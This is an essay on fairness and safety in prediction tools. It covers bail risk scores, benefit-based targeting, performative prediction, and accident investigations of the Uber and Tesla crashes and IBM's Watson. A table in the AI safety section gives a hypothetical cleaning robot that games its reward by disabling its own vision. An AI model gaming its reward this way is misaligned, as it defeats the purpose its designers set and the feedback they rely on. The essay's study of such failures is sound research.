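For pretrial risk scores, the first question requires comparing the tool with the existing human process and with policies that make scores unnecessary, such as releasing everyone charged with a non-violent offence. If the law requires a tool, or if a tool still looks like the best option, the designer moves on to the next question. A pilot can show whether judges follow the recommendations. A procedure that lets a defence lawyer challenge the score, and a model simple enough to explain, would together partly address the third question. The designer should check any off-the-shelf code against local conditions, even if it is labelled "fair", and should state whether the fairness claim concerns the estimate of danger or the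 decision to detain.

The order matters because most technical work starts with the fifth question or skips all of them. Selbst and colleagues allow a designer to stop partway and build something if the published work states what was not examined.

### Can a model be unfair by itself?

Some philosophers reject the premise that fairness applies only to the larger system. Lazar and Stone's *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) argues that a model is unjust if its makers could improve its performance for a disadvantaged group without a disproportionate loss for advantaged groups. One example is software that watches students during exams and works worse for those with darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. On their view, people can criticise that software whatever a university does with its output.

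People who place fairness in the institution have two further objections to judging a model by the decisions it leads to. The first is that the reasoning is circular, because an official wants to justify a decision by pointing to the prediction, but the tester has already judged the prediction by the decision. The second is that an engineer who adjusts a model's predictions until the results look like a just society has taken a choice away from voters and their representatives.

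The exam software is a real problem for the claim that fairness has no meaning for a technical part, but less of a problem for the practical advice. Lazar and Stone's test requires knowing which groups a society has treated badly and why the model fails them, and no one can learn that from a table of scores. They also agree that just outcomes and procedures matter more than just predictions.

Brian Hedden argues that a tool is fair only if each risk score means the same for every group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, whichever group they belong to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his supporting example, about people in room A and room B. Other philosophers object that a room has no history of discrimination. The encyclopedia also describes a case that counts against his view. If COMPAS wrongly flags more Black than white prisoners, that looks unfair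 when the result is more time in prison, but not when the result is access to helpful services. The scores are the same in both cases, so the difference in fairness comes from something outside the tool.

### After a decade of bias audits

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, now agrees with Selbst and colleagues and wants to go further. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he judges that about ten years of campaigning and research on fair algorithms has done little to prevent harm. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, he argues, people could still object to jailing someone for a crime that hasn't happened, or to a score that a defendant can't understand or challenge.

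His more everyday example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders check whether the products can identify good workers. When journalists tested one video-interview tool, adding a bookshelf to the background raised the candidate's score. A tool that picked applicants at random would wrongly reject good ones equally often in every group, so it could pass an audit that compares error rates across groups.

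Narayanan also lists cases in which looking for a discriminatory algorithm did some good. Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, for instance, and a British police force altered a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He says there are few such cases and that none would have happened without public pressure. They're still evidence that a model-level measure can warn of a problem. Narayanan would keep such measures for that purpose only, and he doesn't want designers to treat them as targets.

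The complaint from 2019 remains common. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review comparing software engineering with the human sciences, found it in 20 humanities articles, more than any other criticism of work on AI fairness. The count shows how widely scholars share the view, but not whether institutions that follow it become fairer.

### Language models and unknown uses

Selbst and colleagues (2019) wrote about tools built for a single task. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may screen job applications, draft emails and answer medical questions, so its makers market the portability they warned about. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can make such a model fair in general.

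Comparing error rates between groups requires a population, such as the defendants in one county, and a large collection of text doesn't describe one. Different uses also have opposite requirements. A lender may want a model that has no information about an applicant's sex, while a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. Removing everything that could be sensitive in some use would make the model useless for most uses.

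Fairness also doesn't *compose*, so programs that are each fair can be unfair when used together. Suppose an employer requires applicants to pass two screening programs, each of which passes half the applicants from group A and half from group B. In group A, the same half passes both programs, but in group B, the programs pass different halves, so nobody passes both. An auditor who tested the programs separately would approve each of them. Developers now routinely feed one model's output into another, so this problem is likely to come up often.

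Anthis and colleagues didn't prove their conclusion mathematically, and they allow that someone may invent a definition that avoids these problems. They call fairness "impossible" only across all uses, and they think that testing a model for a particular use is both feasible and necessary. To make such testing possible, they want developers to share information on how people actually use their models. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) reaches a similar position on regulation. Lawmakers can't sensibly cap the disparity in a model's performance when they don't know what people will use it for, so the paper recommends disclosure first, including the categories of use.

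### How far to widen the frame

If fairness belongs to the whole system, a tester needs to know where the system ends. Selbst and colleagues admit that no one can design for every social circumstance, and that a frame that included everything would lose the benefits of abstraction. They recommend that the frame include at least one technical element and one social element.

The invented court shows that this settles little. The tool recommended detaining 20 of the 100 defendants from each group, and the judge declined to detain ten of those from group B. Suppose the judge set bail for those ten, and eight couldn't pay. The jail then holds 20 people from group A and 18 from group B. Now suppose each group has 1,000 residents, and police arrest 100 people from A and 200 from B. At the same detention rates, 20 people from A and 36 from B are in jail.

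| Inside the frame | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool (recommended for detention, per 100 defendants) | 20 | 20 |
| Tool and judge (ordered detained, per 100 defendants) | 20 | 10 |
| Tool, judge and bail money (in jail, per 100 defendants) | 20 | 18 |
| Tool, judge, bail money and police (in jail, per 1,000 residents) | 20 | 36 |

Every row is correct. The tool looks even-handed, the judge appears to favour group B, and the whole system jails group B at nearly twice the rate of group A. A tester who added only one social element would report the second row, which suggests the opposite bias from the last row.

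Later work hasn't supplied a rule for when to stop widening the system's boundary. According to *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), every component of a system, including its environment, helps make it fair or unfair, which is a reason to keep widening. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) ask researchers to examine four things about the boundaries they draw: what they value, how well their model matches the world, who takes part in reaching agreement, and what happens when the model fails. These are sensible prompts, but two careful teams could work through all four and still draw different boundaries. Andrus and colleagues accept that technical work will always need a "bounding box", and ask engineers to explain their choice of box to the people it will affect.

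Selbst and colleagues ask designers to name the decision they are making claims about, which narrows what those claims must cover. A claim about detention has to include whatever happens between the score and jail, including the judge's decision and bail. But naming the decision doesn't settle whether to include the police. A court that only wants to know whether installing the tool would make detention fairer can leave out anything the tool wouldn't change, which may well include arrests. The court would then learn only about the tool's effect, and the system could still be unfair even if the tool made it slightly fairer.

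## The case for treating a prediction tool as a change of policy

A court that wants to know what a risk score would change is asking about cause and effect, like a doctor asking whether patients do better with a new drug than without it. In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018) argued that criminal courts should use statistics mainly for questions of this kind, to find out what makes crime less likely. They thought the dispute over COMPAS had missed the main problem, because both sides assumed the tool was meant to forecast crime and argued about whether its errors fell fairly on different groups.

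### From forecasting crime to reducing it

US courts and prisons have used risk assessments in some form since the 1920s. At first, professionals interviewed offenders to choose a treatment. In the 1970s, as officials lost faith in rehabilitation, statistical tools took over. These relied on facts such as age and criminal record, which predict reoffending well but can't be changed by treatment. From the 1980s, developers added facts that can change, such as employment and drug use, so that staff could pick a suitable programme, although many of these facts were weaker predictors.

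However, the statistical method stayed the same. Regression finds factors that correlate with reoffending, whether or not they cause it. Barabas and colleagues borrow an example from Prins and Reich. Heavy policing of a neighbourhood leads to more re-arrests, and it also makes people resent the police. Resentment therefore predicts re-arrest, and a tool might list it as a target for therapy. But even if therapy removed the resentment, the level of policing and the number of re-arrests would stay the same.

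Barabas and colleagues argue that setting bail is itself an intervention, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues had treated it as almost a pure forecast. They cite evidence that high bail, which often puts people in jail, increases reoffending in the long run. A judge who knows only that a defendant is high-risk has a reason not to release them but doesn't know what would help them return to court. To find that out, Barabas and colleagues recommend running randomised trials where possible and using machine learning to suggest causes worth testing. According to a survey they cite, researchers had evaluated only 16% of interventions in US criminal justice with such trials.

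The paper also says that purely predictive tools fuel mass incarceration, but its evidence for this is weaker. Part of that evidence is that imprisonment rose sharply in the same decades that standardised tools spread, which is the kind of correlation the paper warns against.

### Outcomes with and without a decision

Liu and colleagues developed this idea into a framework for any institution that uses predictions about people. The framework affects how designers choose what to estimate, how testers judge the result, and how managers fit the tool into existing work. Its mathematics comes from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman, who wrote about experiments in agriculture, and Donald Rubin, who extended the approach to studies without randomisation.

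A college might offer advising to students at risk of dropping out, with D = 1 for a student who gets advising and D = 0 for one who doesn't. Each student has two *potential outcomes*, Y(1) with advising and Y(0) without it. The effect of advising on that student is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe directly.

Averages are easier to estimate. The *average treatment effect* is

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

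where E means the average over all students. The *conditional average treatment effect* is the same average among students whose records look like X:

CATE(X) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]

Estimating the effect of advising on dropout from existing records requires two assumptions. Among students with similar records, some must have had advising and some not. The records must also include everything that influenced both who got advising and who dropped out, so the estimate will be wrong if advisers picked students who seemed motivated and the records don't show motivation. A randomised trial satisfies both assumptions, but it doesn't guarantee a third, that helping one student has no effect on the others. Liu and colleagues mention a digital health service that did well in a pilot but not in a larger trial, because the same limited staff had more patients and took longer to reach each one.

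### Ranking by risk or by benefit

If the college has too few advising places, it has to choose who gets them. Raji and colleagues compare two rules:

- Risk: offer a place if E[Y(0) | X] > t
- Benefit: offer a place if E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] > t

The cut-off t depends on how many places there are. The benefit rule assumes that Y is something good, such as graduating, but the risk rule makes sense only if Y is something bad, such as dropping out. If Y has the same meaning in both, one of the rules, as written, will pick the wrong students. From here on, Y = 1 means the student drops out, so the benefit rule becomes E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t.

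Suppose the college has 100 places and two groups of 100 students (the numbers are invented):

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop out without advising | 80 | 40 |
| Drop out with advising | 75 | 20 |
| Dropouts prevented if the group gets all the places | 5 | 20 |

Ranking by risk gives every place to group A and prevents 5 dropouts, while ranking by benefit gives every place to group B and prevents 20. Drawing lots would prevent 12.5 on average, so ranking by risk prevents fewer dropouts than a lottery would, even though its risk estimates are exactly right.

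A college that chose between the two rankings by their AUC as predictors of dropout would pick the risk ranking, which prevents a quarter as many dropouts as the benefit ranking. The risk ranking has an AUC of about 0.71, roughly the same as the New York bail software. The benefit ranking has an AUC of 0.29, which is worse than guessing, because it puts the students least likely to drop out first.

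The two rankings agree when the people at highest risk also gain the most. If advising cut everyone's risk by a quarter, group A would go from 80 to 60 and group B from 40 to 30, so ranking by risk would be right. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may hold for a Los Angeles County programme that predicts who will become homeless, to offer them cash. If a large payment almost always prevents homelessness, the people most likely to become homeless have the most to gain from it.

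### Evidence from randomised trials

US students have to renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 the City University of New York and ideas42, a non-profit that applies behavioural science, ran an experiment with 25,167 community college students. A random half got a series of reminders by text and email, and the share who filed by the recommended deadline rose from 37% to 43%. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, used the results to estimate what the university would have achieved by reminding only half of the students:

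| Students reminded | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| The half least likely to file | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| The half with the largest estimated effects | About 68% |
| The half chosen by the best combined model | About 75% |

Text reminders rarely changed the minds of students who were unlikely to file. They worked better on students who were already close to filing. Reminding the students most likely to file would also have worked quite well, but nobody could have known that without the experiment.

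Prediction was still useful. The best model in the table started from an ordinary forecast of who would file, then used the experiment to estimate how the effect of a reminder varied with that forecast. It did better than direct estimates of the effects, because those were noisy. The experiment measured only early filing, and the deadline wasn't binding, so these results don't show who ended up with more aid or a degree.

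Liu and colleagues describe a similar finding about a US programme that required unemployed people to attend job services if a model predicted they would claim benefits for a long time. The predicted length of a claim was largely unrelated to how much the services helped.

*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) looked for a general relationship between risk and benefit in five randomised trials. The trials tested grants to very poor households in India, job training, a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small school classes in Tennessee. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to gain more on average, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish this.

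When Sharma and Wilder's model had to estimate each person's benefit from the records, ranking by benefit clearly beat ranking by risk in only one of the five cases, class sizes. When they gave the model part of the outcome data in advance, ranking by benefit did better in all five. A model in real use wouldn't have that data, and using it is bound to make a ranking look good, so the second result is best read as an upper limit on the possible gain. A college can estimate risk from its existing records, but to estimate benefit well it needs data on students with and without advising, probably more than most trials collect.

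### Giving priority to the worst-off

The college might still choose group A, because its students are in more trouble and many people think scarce help should go first to those who need it most. But in the invented example, ranking by risk is the better policy only if preventing a dropout in group A counts for more than four times as much as preventing one in group B.

Sharma and Wilder calculated a similar figure from the trials. Where ranking by benefit had an advantage, a policymaker would usually prefer to rank by risk only if they gave someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times the weight of someone at the 25th. Sharma and Wilder call such weights relatively extreme, but note that their comparison assumes a policymaker who cares only about outcomes. Someone who believes that the neediest person has a right to help, however little it achieves, wouldn't accept the comparison.

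Raji and colleagues want agencies to make this choice openly instead of accepting whichever one comes with the available tool. Their example is the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that many American cities used to decide which homeless people should get housing. It takes about an hour and includes sensitive questions about a person's history. Cities adopted it after the federal housing department told them in 2013 to standardise their assessments and put the most vulnerable people first. Ranking by risk therefore followed from a stated aim here, but the questionnaire measured some people's vulnerability poorly, and its developer, OrgCode, eventually announced that cities should phase it out.

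The college has options besides changing the ranking. Since advising does so little for group A, those students may need a different kind of help. The college could also pay for another 100 places. If it currently ranks by risk, doubling the places would prevent 20 more dropouts, while switching to the benefit ranking would prevent 15 more without adding any. Liu and colleagues cite theoretical work which found that when resources are very scarce, adding more usually does more good than targeting them better.

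### Why correct alerts overstate the harm avoided

A hospital can run a new alert silently on old records and count the *true positives*, meaning the patients whom it would have flagged and who did deteriorate. It is tempting to read this as the number of patients the alert would save. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, show that it is only an upper limit, since treatment doesn't always work. Let ρ be a patient's risk with treatment divided by the risk without it. If ρ is the same for every patient,

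outcomes prevented = (1 − ρ) × true positives

If half of true positives lead to a prevented bad outcome (ρ = 0.5), an alert with 100 true positives prevents 50 bad outcomes and one with 80 prevents 40. The hospital could therefore use sensitivity to choose the better alert without knowing ρ.

Sensitivity stops being a good guide to an alert's benefit if treatment helps some patients more than others. Suppose 200 patients will deteriorate and each of two alerts catches 100 of them. One catches patients who are already too ill to respond to treatment, and the other catches patients who can still recover. Both have a sensitivity of 50%, but only the second does much good.

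Alerts that update every hour cause another problem. Once a nurse acts on the first alert, the patient's later readings change, so old records in which nobody acted no longer show what would happen next. Researchers also count these alerts in different ways. Schuler and colleagues applied three methods to scores from the Advanced Alert Monitor, with an alert whenever the risk went above 4%:

| What counts as an alert | Alerts | Correct |
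|---|---|---|
| Every hour above the cut-off | 406,987 | 28,879 (7%) |
| Only the score four hours after admission | 12,591 | 904 (7%) |
| Only the first alert for each patient | 61,753 | 8,351 (14%) |

They recommend counting first alerts. If staff ignore later ones, this gives a fair estimate of the number of alerts and an upper limit on the outcomes prevented, while counting every hour estimates nothing useful without strong assumptions.

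In one simulated trial, the "patients" were points drifting along a line, and treatment pushed them back unless they were already moving too fast. On old data, an alert with a cut-off of 0.4 was slightly more precise than one with a cut-off of 0.2 (80% against 77%), but had about half as many true positives. In the simulated trial, the 0.4 alert prevented 74 bad outcomes and the 0.2 alert prevented 606, because the 0.4 alert usually came too late. The simulation is too simple for the size of that gap to mean much for real patients, but it shows that a count of correct alerts can be badly misleading when timing matters.

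### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce *performative* predictions, which influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. A prediction can also help prevent the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that in medicine, the purpose of predicting an illness is often to prevent it. If the invented college advised group B, the advising would reduce dropouts from the predicted 40 to 20, and the model would look inaccurate to an auditor.

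Companies usually respond to such errors by retraining the model on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues worked out where repeated retraining leads. Write Err(a, b) for the average error of model b among people whom the bank treats according to model a. Model a is *performatively stable* if

Err(a, a) ≤ Err(a, b) for every model b

In other words, no other model fits the resulting population better, so retraining changes nothing. Model a is *performatively optimal* if

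Err(a, a) ≤ Err(b, b) for every model b

which compares each model on the population that it would itself bring about.

These can be different models. The following numbers are invented, but the calculation is theirs. Suppose 70% of risky applicants would default if forecasts had no effect, and each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the default rate. If the bank forecasts 70%, then 74% default. If it retrains and forecasts 74%, then 74.8% default. With further retraining, the forecast settles at 75% and matches the default rate. It would then pass an accuracy test, even though the bank's own forecasts would be causing 5 of every 75 defaults.

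The optimal model forecasts a default rate of 83%, and 77% of customers default. The forecast is too high, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because outcomes are easier to predict when they are closer to certain. The bank would therefore reduce its error by driving more customers into default. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes between *learning* about a population and *steering* it. A bank that looks only at its error rate can't tell whether learning or steering has improved its forecasts.

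Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a stable model if the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the population. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that keep updating as data arrive also reach stability. But simple retraining can alternate between two predictions indefinitely. Suppose the college has enough places to advise everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. Its model predicts 40% for group B, so the college advises those students, and 20% drop out. The retrained model predicts 20%, so the college stops advising them, and 40% drop out. The next model predicts 40% again.

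This theory supports the view that installing a model is a change of policy, and *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes deployment as a causal intervention. But the theory is mostly about accuracy. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers look for models that perform well on the population those models produce. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape people's outcomes and still make forecasts that no practical test can distinguish from the truth, and then raises the question of whether they have any value. Raji and colleagues add that the theory usually omits the decision between the prediction and the outcome. In the bank's case, that decision is what interest rate to charge, and the bank could lower the rate.

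### Testing and installing a tool as a policy

The effect of a score is hard to measure because the software calculates it from the student's record, so no two students have identical records but different scores. The college can, however, vary the policy, Z. It could show advisers the scores in a random selection of cases, give the tool to randomly chosen advisers, or compare the years before and after it introduced the tool. The last option is the easiest but the least reliable, since other things may have changed at the same time.

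Raji and colleagues recommend measuring separately whether the tool changes decisions and whether those decisions change outcomes. If dropout doesn't fall because advisers ignore the scores, the college might present the scores differently or train the advisers. If advisers follow the scores but advising doesn't help, the college needs better advising. Comparing dropout rates alone can't distinguish these cases, so it can only help the college decide whether to keep the tool.

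The same prediction can be part of very different policies. A judge may see a defendant's risk of reoffending before deciding whether to release them. In Liu and colleagues' hospital example, staff see a patient's risk of returning only after discharge, and use it to offer extra support. Liu and colleagues also describe a list Chicago built of people likely to be involved in violence. The researchers behind the list meant it for social services, but the city used it more for arrests, and an outside evaluation found no benefit.

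### Choosing an outcome and keeping records

Neither targeting rule works until somebody decides what Y is. For a time, Cook County, Illinois, used risk scores to recommend which defendants to supervise before trial. Liu and colleagues estimated that supervision reduced missed court dates more for white defendants than for Black and Hispanic defendants, so ranking by benefit could change who gets supervised. They don't think the analysis is strong enough to settle policy. A more basic difficulty is that supervision in Cook County means electronic monitoring, which benefits the court when a defendant turns up but takes away some of the defendant's freedom. Combining the two into one Y requires a judgement, which the formulas can't provide, about how much freedom a kept court date is worth.

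The framework also requires records that connect each score to a decision and each decision to its result. Raji and colleagues found that New York City publishes a lot about its bail risk tool, but not how judges' decisions change with its recommendations. Other researchers have studied how detention affects defendants' cases there, but without data on the scores, so nobody can combine their findings with the city's published information to trace a score to its result.

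Even complete records can mislead if they mix people who got help with people who didn't. If the college had already been advising half of group B, its records would show a dropout rate of 30%, which is too low for students without advising and too high for students with it. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest predicting the outcome both without advising, E[Y(0) | X], and with it, E[Y(1) | X], so that the estimates remain useful if the college expands or cancels the programme.

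### Good results from an unacceptable process

A court could reduce missed court dates with a procedure that no defendant can understand or challenge, and this would look like a success in a trial that measured only missed dates. Liu and colleagues warn that institutions tend to undervalue things that are hard to count, such as a person's dignity and autonomy. Raji and colleagues say that an evaluation should also cover effects on procedure. Researchers can survey defendants about whether they felt fairly treated. But Narayanan objects to jailing people for crimes that haven't happened, and researchers can't settle that objection with a trial because it isn't about effects.

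Comparing a tool with current practice also sets a low standard if current practice is bad. A tool could meet that standard by helping an agency ration a service that the government could afford to give everyone. Liu and colleagues accept that better targeting can distract from larger reforms.

One suggested alternative to ranking people is a lottery. If the college drew lots for its 100 places, it would prevent seven or eight fewer dropouts than if it ranked students by benefit. But every student would have the same chance, and those who missed out would know exactly why. The college can use a trial of advising to estimate how many more students would drop out under a lottery, but the trial can't determine whether that difference is acceptable.

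## The case that accidents come from the whole organisation

The criticism that Selbst and colleagues made of fairness research has also been made of AI safety, the field that tries to stop AI systems from causing harm. Some of the best evidence for it comes from accident investigators, who trace a single event back through the software, the person in charge of it and the company that employed that person.

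### Accidents as faults in the machine

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, drew up a widely cited list of research problems. They say that an accident happens when a designer has an objective in mind, but the system built and deployed for it produces "harmful and unexpected results". They sort accidents by where the design or training went wrong, and illustrate them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

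| What went wrong | Research problem | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| The designer gave it the wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that route is faster |
| The designer gave it the wrong objective | Reward hacking | Earns its reward for seeing no mess by disabling its own vision |
| Checking the true objective is too expensive to do often | Scalable oversight | Throws away a stray phone because it can rarely ask whose it is |
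| It learned badly from a correct objective | Safe exploration | Tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| It learned badly from a correct objective | Distributional shift | Uses its office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

People appear in this list mainly as designers and as a source of feedback. Amodei and colleagues also thought that systems that only make recommendations to people usually have limited potential to cause harm, but a bail score is a recommendation and can help put somebody in jail.

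In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for real failures that fitted three of the five problems. They argue that in each case the causes went well beyond the technology.

### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own sensors and software. Raji and Dobbe treat the case as a failure of safe exploration, because Uber was using public roads to improve software it expected to make mistakes.

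The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the US. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

- 5.6 seconds before impact, the sensors detected the woman. The software labelled her a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". With each new label it discarded its record of her movements, so it couldn't predict that she was crossing.
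- 1.2 seconds before impact, the software registered an emergency. It held off braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms, and gave the operator no warning.
- 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and started to slow the car gently. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash.
- 0.02 seconds before impact, the operator began to steer away. Her phone had been streaming a television show, and she had looked up only about a second before the crash.

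The software had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it kept losing track of where the woman had been. Uber later fixed these faults, and in its simulation the new software recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact. But experimental software will always have other faults, so it also matters what else could have prevented the crash, which a purely technical diagnosis would leave out.

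| Safeguard | What had happened to it |
|---|---|
| The Volvo's own emergency braking | Uber had switched it off to avoid radar interference. In a re-creation of the crash, a standard Volvo avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. |
| The operator | She was looking at her phone. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. |
| A second operator | Uber had stopped using one about five months earlier, which allowed it to run more test cars. |
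| Cameras facing the operator | Managers rarely checked the videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked hers. |
| A safety manager | Uber's self-driving unit had none. Its head of operations had the job as an extra duty. |

The unit also knew that jaywalkers were a danger. Its operators trained for them and said they encountered them routinely, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. But the unit did not use this knowledge when it designed the software.

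However, Raji and Dobbe overstate the official finding when they write that the NTSB declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" to be the cause. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, which resulted from the company's safety culture, as contributing factors. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, came closer to their view. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes him describing the actions of both the car and the operator as "symptoms of a deeper problem".

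People are bad at watching for rare failures, and the investigators cite research showing that they get worse at it as the failures become rarer. Better software can therefore make the person supervising it less reliable, though driverless taxis avoid this problem by having no operator on board. A company that measures only the software's error rate will miss the decline in supervision.

### Autopilot on the wrong road

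In May 2016 a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, and a Tesla Model S drove underneath its trailer at 74 mph, killing the Tesla's driver. He was using Autopilot, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set speed. Autopilot didn't recognise the truck or brake.

Raji and Dobbe say that press coverage concentrated on the software's failure to tell the truck's white side from the sky. But Tesla hadn't designed the system to detect crossing traffic. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, asked other manufacturers about their emergency braking, and none had designed theirs for crossing traffic either. The agency tested the Tesla and found no defect.

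NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) covers the same crash but also examines the driver and the road. During the 37 minutes Autopilot was on, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds and warned him seven times to hold it. The owner's manual limited the steering feature to roads with entry and exit ramps, and required the driver's full attention. The car's map data could distinguish such roads from others, but Autopilot still worked on a highway where trucks could turn across his path.

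The investigators began their statement of the probable cause with the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. They added that Autopilot's design contributed by allowing that overreliance. Both drivers had enough time to see each other and prevent the crash.

Some AI safety researchers work on *safe interruptibility*, or ensuring that people can stop a machine. Raji and Dobbe point out that the Tesla already had this property, since the driver only had to touch the brake. He didn't, and the car had no good way to tell whether he was paying attention. It measured the force of his hands on the wheel, which the NTSB calls a poor substitute for monitoring attention, because driving depends on looking at the road.

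Tesla later changed Autopilot to warn drivers sooner but still let them use it on any road with clear lane markings. After a very similar fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, the NTSB again blamed overreliance, and this time also blamed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for.

### Watson and the missing patient records

The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to advise doctors on cancer treatment. According to Raji and Dobbe, privacy laws kept Watson's developers from using patient records, so they relied on official guidelines and journal articles. The advice was often too general to be useful, and the project ended without any doctor trusting the tool enough to use it on patients.

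Raji and Dobbe treat this as a problem of scalable oversight, because the developers couldn't check the tool against what they really cared about. A technical researcher might look for ways to learn more from limited feedback, but would then be accepting a shortage created by the law, without asking whether the hospital had picked a suitable task. Raji and Dobbe say that Watson did better with genetic data, which laboratories record in a consistent format.

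The evidence about Watson is weaker than the evidence about the two crashes. Raji and Dobbe cite an internal investigation that, judging by its title, was a review of purchasing procedures. They also link the project's failure to a cancer drug from 2018, which changed the treatment guidelines after tests on only 55 patients, four of them with lung cancer. They say Watson couldn't adapt to so few cases. But their source for the project's closure dates from 2017, so the drug can't explain the closure.

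Their remaining problem, negative side effects, shows a gap in the 2016 definition of an accident. Netflix ran a contest to improve its film recommendations, and customers sued over the exposure of their viewing records. Raji and Dobbe argue that a company may knowingly accept harm to others because its product improves. Such harm is expected, so the definition excludes it, however serious it is.

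### Safety as a matter of control

Engineers who work on aircraft and other dangerous machinery have a discipline called *system safety*. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) quotes Nancy Leveson, one of the field's pioneers, who defines it as managing hazards through analysis, design and management procedures. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of her lessons to AI.

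The first lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The Tesla's braking system did what its designers had specified, and the driver still died. An unreliable system can also be safe if its failures can't do much damage. When Uber resumed testing, it kept its cars on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, where the same mistake would be less likely to kill someone.

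Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe safety as an emergent property, one that comes from how a system's parts interact. They accept that responsible design requires good benchmark results, but say these can't establish that a system is safe. One of their examples is Boeing, which told regulators that a subsystem for its 737 MAX had already worked well in a military tanker. The subsystem differed in important ways on the new plane, pilots didn't know about the differences, and fatal crashes followed.

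Kroll and colleagues also criticise estimating risk by multiplying the failure rates of separate parts. Suppose a test car has three safeguards, each of which fails in one emergency out of 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million emergencies (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if pressure to run more cars with fewer staff weakens all three enough that they fail together in one emergency out of 1,000, the car is unprotected about a thousand times as often as the calculation predicts. An engineer who tested each safeguard separately would be unlikely to notice this shared weakness.

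Leveson proposes instead to set *constraints*, rules that the system must always obey, and to work out who or what will enforce them. She calls the hierarchy of people, rules and machines that does this a *safety control structure*. Governments regulate companies, managers write procedures, and operators supervise machines, while information about problems travels back up. In Tempe the structure was weak at nearly every level. Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests, and the federal government only invited developers to submit safety reports. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had done so, while 62 had permits to test in California alone.

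Dobbe lists four things that anyone or anything in control needs:

- a goal, including the constraints to enforce
- the power to act
- information about what is happening
- an accurate model of the process

He argues that all four were faulty or missing in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. For example, the risk classification system had no information about what the accusations did to families, some of whom lost their homes.

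### A hazard analysis of the hospital alert

Leveson's method for finding such gaps is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts it to AI, remarks on how little empirical work of this kind exists. For the hospital alert from the first section, an analysis might go like this (the details are invented):

1. **Name the loss.** A patient dies or suffers lasting harm from a deterioration that staff could have treated.
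2. **Name the hazard.** Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if outside conditions are bad enough. Here, it is that a patient is getting worse and nobody who could treat them knows.
3. **Turn the hazard into a constraint.** A nurse or doctor must examine a patient within 15 minutes of their readings passing a set limit.
4. **Draw the control structure.** Managers decide on staffing and the alert's cut-off, the alert pages nurses, and nurses treat patients or call doctors. In return, nurses tell managers about false alarms and missed patients.
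5. **Ask how each action could go wrong.** The alert might not page anyone. It might call a nurse away from a patient in greater danger, page too late, or stop paging before anyone arrives.
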